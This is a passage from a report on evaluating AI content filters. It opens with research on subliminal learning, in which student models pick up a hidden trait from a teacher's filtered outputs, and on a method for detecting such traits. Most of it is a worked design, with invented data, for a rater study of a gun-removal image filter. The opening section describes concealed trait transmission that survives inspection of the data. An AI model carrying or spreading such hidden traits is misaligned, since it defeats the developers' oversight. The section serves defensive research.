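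Filtering may have added to the signal. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so which tasks survived could carry information. Dang and colleagues don't think this fully explains the transfer, because the trait also passed to students of larger models, where the filter removed far fewer plans.

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters in practice. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. Most of the wolf preference disappeared when they removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training. The effect also vanished when they retrained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small add-on. They couldn't test whether the same explanation covers the effects that Cloud and colleagues found in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning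 service works. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models than between copies of the same one. Subliminal learning doesn't directly endanger people who read the filtered outputs, but a company that trains models on those outputs can't rely on inspecting them to rule out harm.

The company can instead compare the student's behaviour with that of a student of a harmless teacher, but it has to know which behaviour to test. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a way to look for an unknown trait. They train copies of one model on several different datasets from the same teacher and compare how the weights change. The changes from learning skills should vary with the task, while a hidden trait should change the weights similarly each time. They then exaggerate the shared change until the trait shows up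 in the model's answers. In their tests, this revealed animal preferences without labels for them. The method always finds a shared change, even if there is no hidden trait, so someone still has to read the exaggerated answers and decide what they mean.

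## What would a complete study look like?

A complete study can fit into one session per rater if the researchers make most decisions before anyone rates a picture. The following example uses an invented company, filter and data, but a real team would do the same calculations.

The company's filter finds handguns in generated pictures and replaces them with phones. The operator can choose how far the edit extends beyond the gun. To keep as much of the picture as possible, the company wants the narrowest edit that hides the gun even from viewers who know how people hold guns.

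### Decisions made in advance

The team generates 90 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows people with handguns, and the other shows a folded umbrella of about the same size in place of each gun. Three checkers look at all 180 pictures, and the team keeps the first 60 pairs in which every checker sees a gun in the first picture and none in the second. The people and settings match within each pair, but the poses don't have to, because a shooting stance is one of the traces the filter might leave, and matching the poses would hide it.

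The filter turns each gun into a phone, and the sham edits do the same to each umbrella. The four edit strengths are margins of 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the gun's length, and each umbrella gets the same margin as its paired gun. For a filter that edits in rounds, as *SafeEditor* does, the number of rounds could serve as the edit strength.

Twenty of the raters belong to shooting clubs, and the other 20 have never handled a gun. Each rater sees all 120 pictures once, in random order, with 15 pairs at each margin. The team rotates the margins so that five raters from each group judge each picture at each margin. That gives 600 signal and 600 noise judgments per margin, half from each group. In medical imaging, readers often interpret the same case twice, and the two readings are often at least a month apart, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. This study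 avoids that wait by showing each rater each source only once.

Raters are asked whether the person was holding a gun before the edit, and they answer "certainly not", "probably not", "probably" or "certainly". The last two answers count as yes. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* likewise used both a confidence score and a yes-or-no decision for every case. The team tells raters that half of the people had a gun, because the two groups might otherwise start with different guesses about the proportion and set different criteria, although medical studies usually withhold this kind of information.

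The largest tolerable d′ is 0.5, which corresponds to 64% correct in a forced choice. The filter passes at a given margin only if the upper bound on d′ is below 0.5 in both groups. The team tests the four margins from widest to narrowest and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. It records this plan in a dated document before collecting any data.

The study is too small for a stricter limit, although one would be safer. If raters say yes to 5% of pictures, a perfect filter would meet a limit of 0.3 only 43% of the time in each group. It would meet a limit of 0.5 about 79% of the time in each group and about 62% of the time in both groups at once.

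### The results

| Margin | Raters | H | F | d′ (90% interval) | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Familiar | 71% ±5 | 10% ±3 | 1.83 (1.59 to 2.08) | 0.36 ±0.12 |
| 0% | Unfamiliar | 52% ±6 | 11% ±4 | 1.28 (1.04 to 1.51) | 0.59 ±0.12 |
| 25% | Familiar | 38% ±5 | 7% ±3 | 1.17 (0.91 to 1.43) | 0.89 ±0.13 |
| 25% | Unfamiliar | 18% ±4 | 8% ±3 | 0.49 (0.23 to 0.75) | 1.16 ±0.13 |
| 50% | Familiar | 15% ±4 | 3% ±2 | 0.84 (0.51 to 1.17) | 1.46 ±0.17 |
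| 50% | Unfamiliar | 5% ±2 | 4% ±2 | 0.11 (−0.24 to 0.45) | 1.70 ±0.17 |
| 100% | Familiar | 6% ±3 | 5% ±2 | 0.09 (−0.24 to 0.42) | 1.60 ±0.16 |
| 100% | Unfamiliar | 4% ±2 | 5% ±2 | −0.11 (−0.45 to 0.24) | 1.70 ±0.17 |

All the margins of error are at the 90% level, so the equivalence test uses the upper end of each d′ interval. The margins assume a correlation of 0.1 between answers about the same picture. A real study would use a mixed model to estimate that correlation and the differences between raters.

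The filter passes at the 100% margin and fails at 50%. At 50%, though, the verdict depends on which number the company looks at.

| Number at the 50% margin | Value | Verdict it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition percentage, all raters | 10% | Release |
| d′, unfamiliar raters | 0.11 (−0.24 to 0.45) | Release |
| d′, all raters pooled | 0.53 (0.26 to 0.80) | Hold back, though the leak may be within the limit |
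| d′, familiar raters | 0.84 (0.51 to 1.17) | Hold back, because the leak exceeds the limit |

A filter with a recognition percentage of 10%, about the figure the *REVISION* abstract reports, can look successful even though shooters, at a d′ of 0.84, could tell which of two pictures had the gun source 72% of the time. They seldom say yes to a single picture because all they can see is someone with a phone.

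Some of the fall in recognition between the 0% and 50% margins also comes from familiar raters becoming more cautious about saying yes. Their false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 3%. If it had stayed at 10%, with the same d′ they had at the 50% margin, they would have said yes to 33% of the gun sources at that margin instead of 15%.

The confidence ratings support the result. If every rating except "certainly not" counts as a yes, familiar raters' hit rate at the 50% margin is 48% and their false-alarm rate is 19%. That gives a d′ of 0.83, with a narrower interval of 0.61 to 1.04.

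The team also looks at which pictures leaked. In 12 of the 60 gun sources, the person held the gun in both hands with arms outstretched. These pictures account for 23 of the familiar raters' 45 yes answers at the 50% margin. If the company used a wide edit for two-handed poses and a 50% margin for the rest, the other 48 pictures would still have a d′ of about 0.55, assuming their false-alarm rate was also 3%. The team would also need new pictures to test the idea, because it found the pattern in the same data it would be using to justify the change.

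### What it costs

The table compares this study with a recognition survey on the scale of the one Singh and colleagues ran. Its figures are based on 10 seconds per picture and 15 minutes per rater for consent, practice and debriefing, plus 10 minutes of breaks in the longer study.

| | Complete study | Recognition survey |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 4,800 | 1,260 |
| Hours, including checkers | 31.5 | 12 |
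| Viewings of unedited harmful pictures | 270 | 630 |
| Viewings of edited harmful pictures | 2,400 | 630 |

The complete study takes about two and a half times as many hours. Outside raters earned £9 an hour in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), and at that rate raters' pay would total about £280 instead of £110. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) paid 15–20 Canadian dollars an hour. Both rates are probably too low for distressing work, since *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) advises considering local wages and paying extra for any risks. Even if doubled, raters' pay would be less than the cost of the staff time needed to make good sham edits.

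The survey and the complete study are harder to compare on exposure. The survey shows every rater 18 unedited pictures. In the complete study, only the three checkers see unedited pictures, but the raters see far more edited versions of harmful pictures. This hardly matters for guns, but a failed edit of a gory picture could be as upsetting as the original.

### Protecting the raters

Most of the evidence of harm comes from professional content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators in several countries and followed a smaller US sample. About 26% of the moderators in each group had probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42–49% had probable depression. A study of 134 African moderators, described in Think Global Health's *Data Workers and the Mental Toll of Cleaning the Internet*, found moderate to severe distress in more than half.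 Former moderators were worse off than current ones.

We can't infer from these rates how a 45-minute session would affect raters. Gauthier and colleagues also conclude that the risk depends on workplace culture and ways of coping as well as the amount of exposure. But online raters may do several such tasks in a day, usually without an employer's support, so a complete study would ask what else they have viewed that day.

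UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* proposes that moderators see at most one hour of egregious content a day and five hours a week. *STEMTOX* (2025) limited annotators to 50 memes a day and held daily 15-minute well-being sessions. The gun study is within the union's limit, but each rater sees 60 pictures from harmful sources. A gore study would be better split into two sessions on different days, with 30 such pictures in each. The union also recommends blurring pictures and showing them in greyscale, but that would change what this study measures.

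**Milder proxies.** *Intrusive Memories of Trauma in the Laboratory* suggests showing participants the mildest film that produces the effect under study. The gun pictures therefore show nobody being threatened or hurt. The team can also pilot the study with cordless drills by adding them to the filter's list of forbidden objects. That would show whether the four margins cover a useful range without exposing anyone to harmful content. The pilot can't replace the main study, because the filter may detect drills less reliably and shooters have no special knowledge of them. For sexual images of children, researchers can only use a proxy, because such images are illegal to make or possess in most countries.

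Proxies may also simplify ethics approval. University of Massachusetts guidance requires specific protections for studies that use unpleasant images from a standard psychological picture set. Studies that use only pleasant or neutral images from the set don't automatically need a full board review.

**Consent.** Singh and colleagues gave their volunteers consent and content-warning forms, but practice elsewhere is uneven. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design sensitive tasks for crowdworkers and found no shared standard for disclosing risks. Many saw a trade-off between warning workers and getting good data. Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Worker Discretion Advised* that workers want clear, specific warnings, while task designers may fear that such warnings will deter people. They also cite evidence that some warnings make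 people more anxious before they see the content.

In the gun study, a specific warning doesn't affect the data, because raters already know from the question what to look for. A study with uninformed raters is harder to run fairly, but researchers could warn them about all the categories they might see without saying which ones the filter removes.

**Skipping and breaks.** *How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content?*, a guide from the rater-recruitment platform Prolific, tells researchers to label generative-AI tasks by type and severity, let participants skip without penalty, and debrief them before they finish. Masakhane's *Annotator Safety and Mental Health* also recommends regular breaks and task rotation. Rastogi and colleagues hid each AI image until the rater pressed a button, and let raters skip any image or leave at any time.

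Participants who can skip pictures "without penalty" must not lose pay for doing so. Two moderators told UNI Global Union that they could switch off egregious content, but that they then often got little or no work and no pay for the time. Everyone in the gun study therefore receives pay for the full session, however many pictures they skip.

Skips also affect the results, because a rater may skip a picture after recognising what it showed. Suppose familiar raters had skipped 12 of the 300 gun sources at the 100% margin and none of the sham edits. Leaving those trials out would give a d′ of 0.11, and the filter would pass. Counting them as "yes" answers would raise d′ to 0.36, with an upper bound of 0.67, and the filter would fail.

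**Early stopping.** The team sets one stopping rule for welfare, such as pausing the study if two raters leave because of distress. It can also set a rule based on the data. After ten raters from each group, results like those in the table would already show that the 0% and 25% margins fail for familiar raters. Dropping both would halve the number of pictures the last 20 raters see and cut the total viewings of edited gun sources from 2,400 to 1,800. The team needs a statistical correction if it stops early to declare a pass, but not if it stops because the filter has clearly failed, since that doesn't make the filter more likely to pass.

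The people who prepare the pictures also need protection because they see the unedited ones. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026) recommends getting ethics approval and completing a data protection assessment before the work starts, and working in pairs or teams. The *Playbook* advises companies without an ethics board to follow the same practices.

Platform workers may soon have a legal right to walk away from work that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. The right is in the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) from the ILO, the UN's labour agency. The ILO adopted the convention on 12 June 2026, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026). It takes effect 12 months after two countries ratify it, so it can't bind anyone before June 2027. Few picture-rating tasks would be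 dangerous enough to qualify, so a study's own rules on when raters can stop should be more generous.

### A cheaper version

A small team can limit the study to the edit strength it plans to release and to raters who know the content. Six raters each see 40 side-by-side pairs. Each pair contains one filtered gun source and one sham edit, and the rater picks the one that used to contain a gun. The gun source appears on the left in half of the pairs.

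This gives 240 answers and takes about two and a half hours of rater time. With the same limit of 0.5 and the same correlation between answers, the filter passes if raters pick the gun source at most 138 times. A perfect filter would pass about 97% of the time. With the invented filter at its 50% margin, raters would pick the gun source about 174 times, so the filter would fail.

For a simple pass or fail, this version gives a more precise result than the large study gives for familiar raters at one margin. It doesn't show how often people would report a gun in a single picture, how much the margin matters or what unfamiliar viewers perceive. With only six raters, it also gives little information about how much raters differ. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* quotes advice to use at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are meant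 to apply to other readers and cases.

A team that can only run a recognition survey should at least replace the unedited pictures with sham edits. This lets the team measure a false-alarm rate without collecting more judgments.

### What any report should state

Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, reviewed how medical studies with several readers report their design, models, assumptions and results. A filter study should cover the same ground, along with some details specific to filters:

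- how the researchers made the source pictures, who checked them, and how many they rejected or disputed
- how they chose the benign pictures and made the sham edits
- the filter's version and settings, and the share of harmful pictures that its detector missed
- how many raters took part, how the researchers recruited them, and how they established who was familiar with the content
- the exact question and answer options, and what raters knew about the content and its prevalence
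- the largest tolerable d′, the main analysis, and the date on which the researchers fixed both
- the number of yes answers on signal and noise trials, for each strength and rater group
- d′ and c with intervals, the treatment of rates of 0 or 1, and whether the intervals allow for differences between both raters and pictures
- the results for each picture, including the worst ones
- Unsure answers, skips and withdrawals, separately for signal and noise trials where possible
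- ethics approval, warnings, pay, the amount of harmful material each person saw, and any reports of distress
- the raw answers, without anything that identifies the raters
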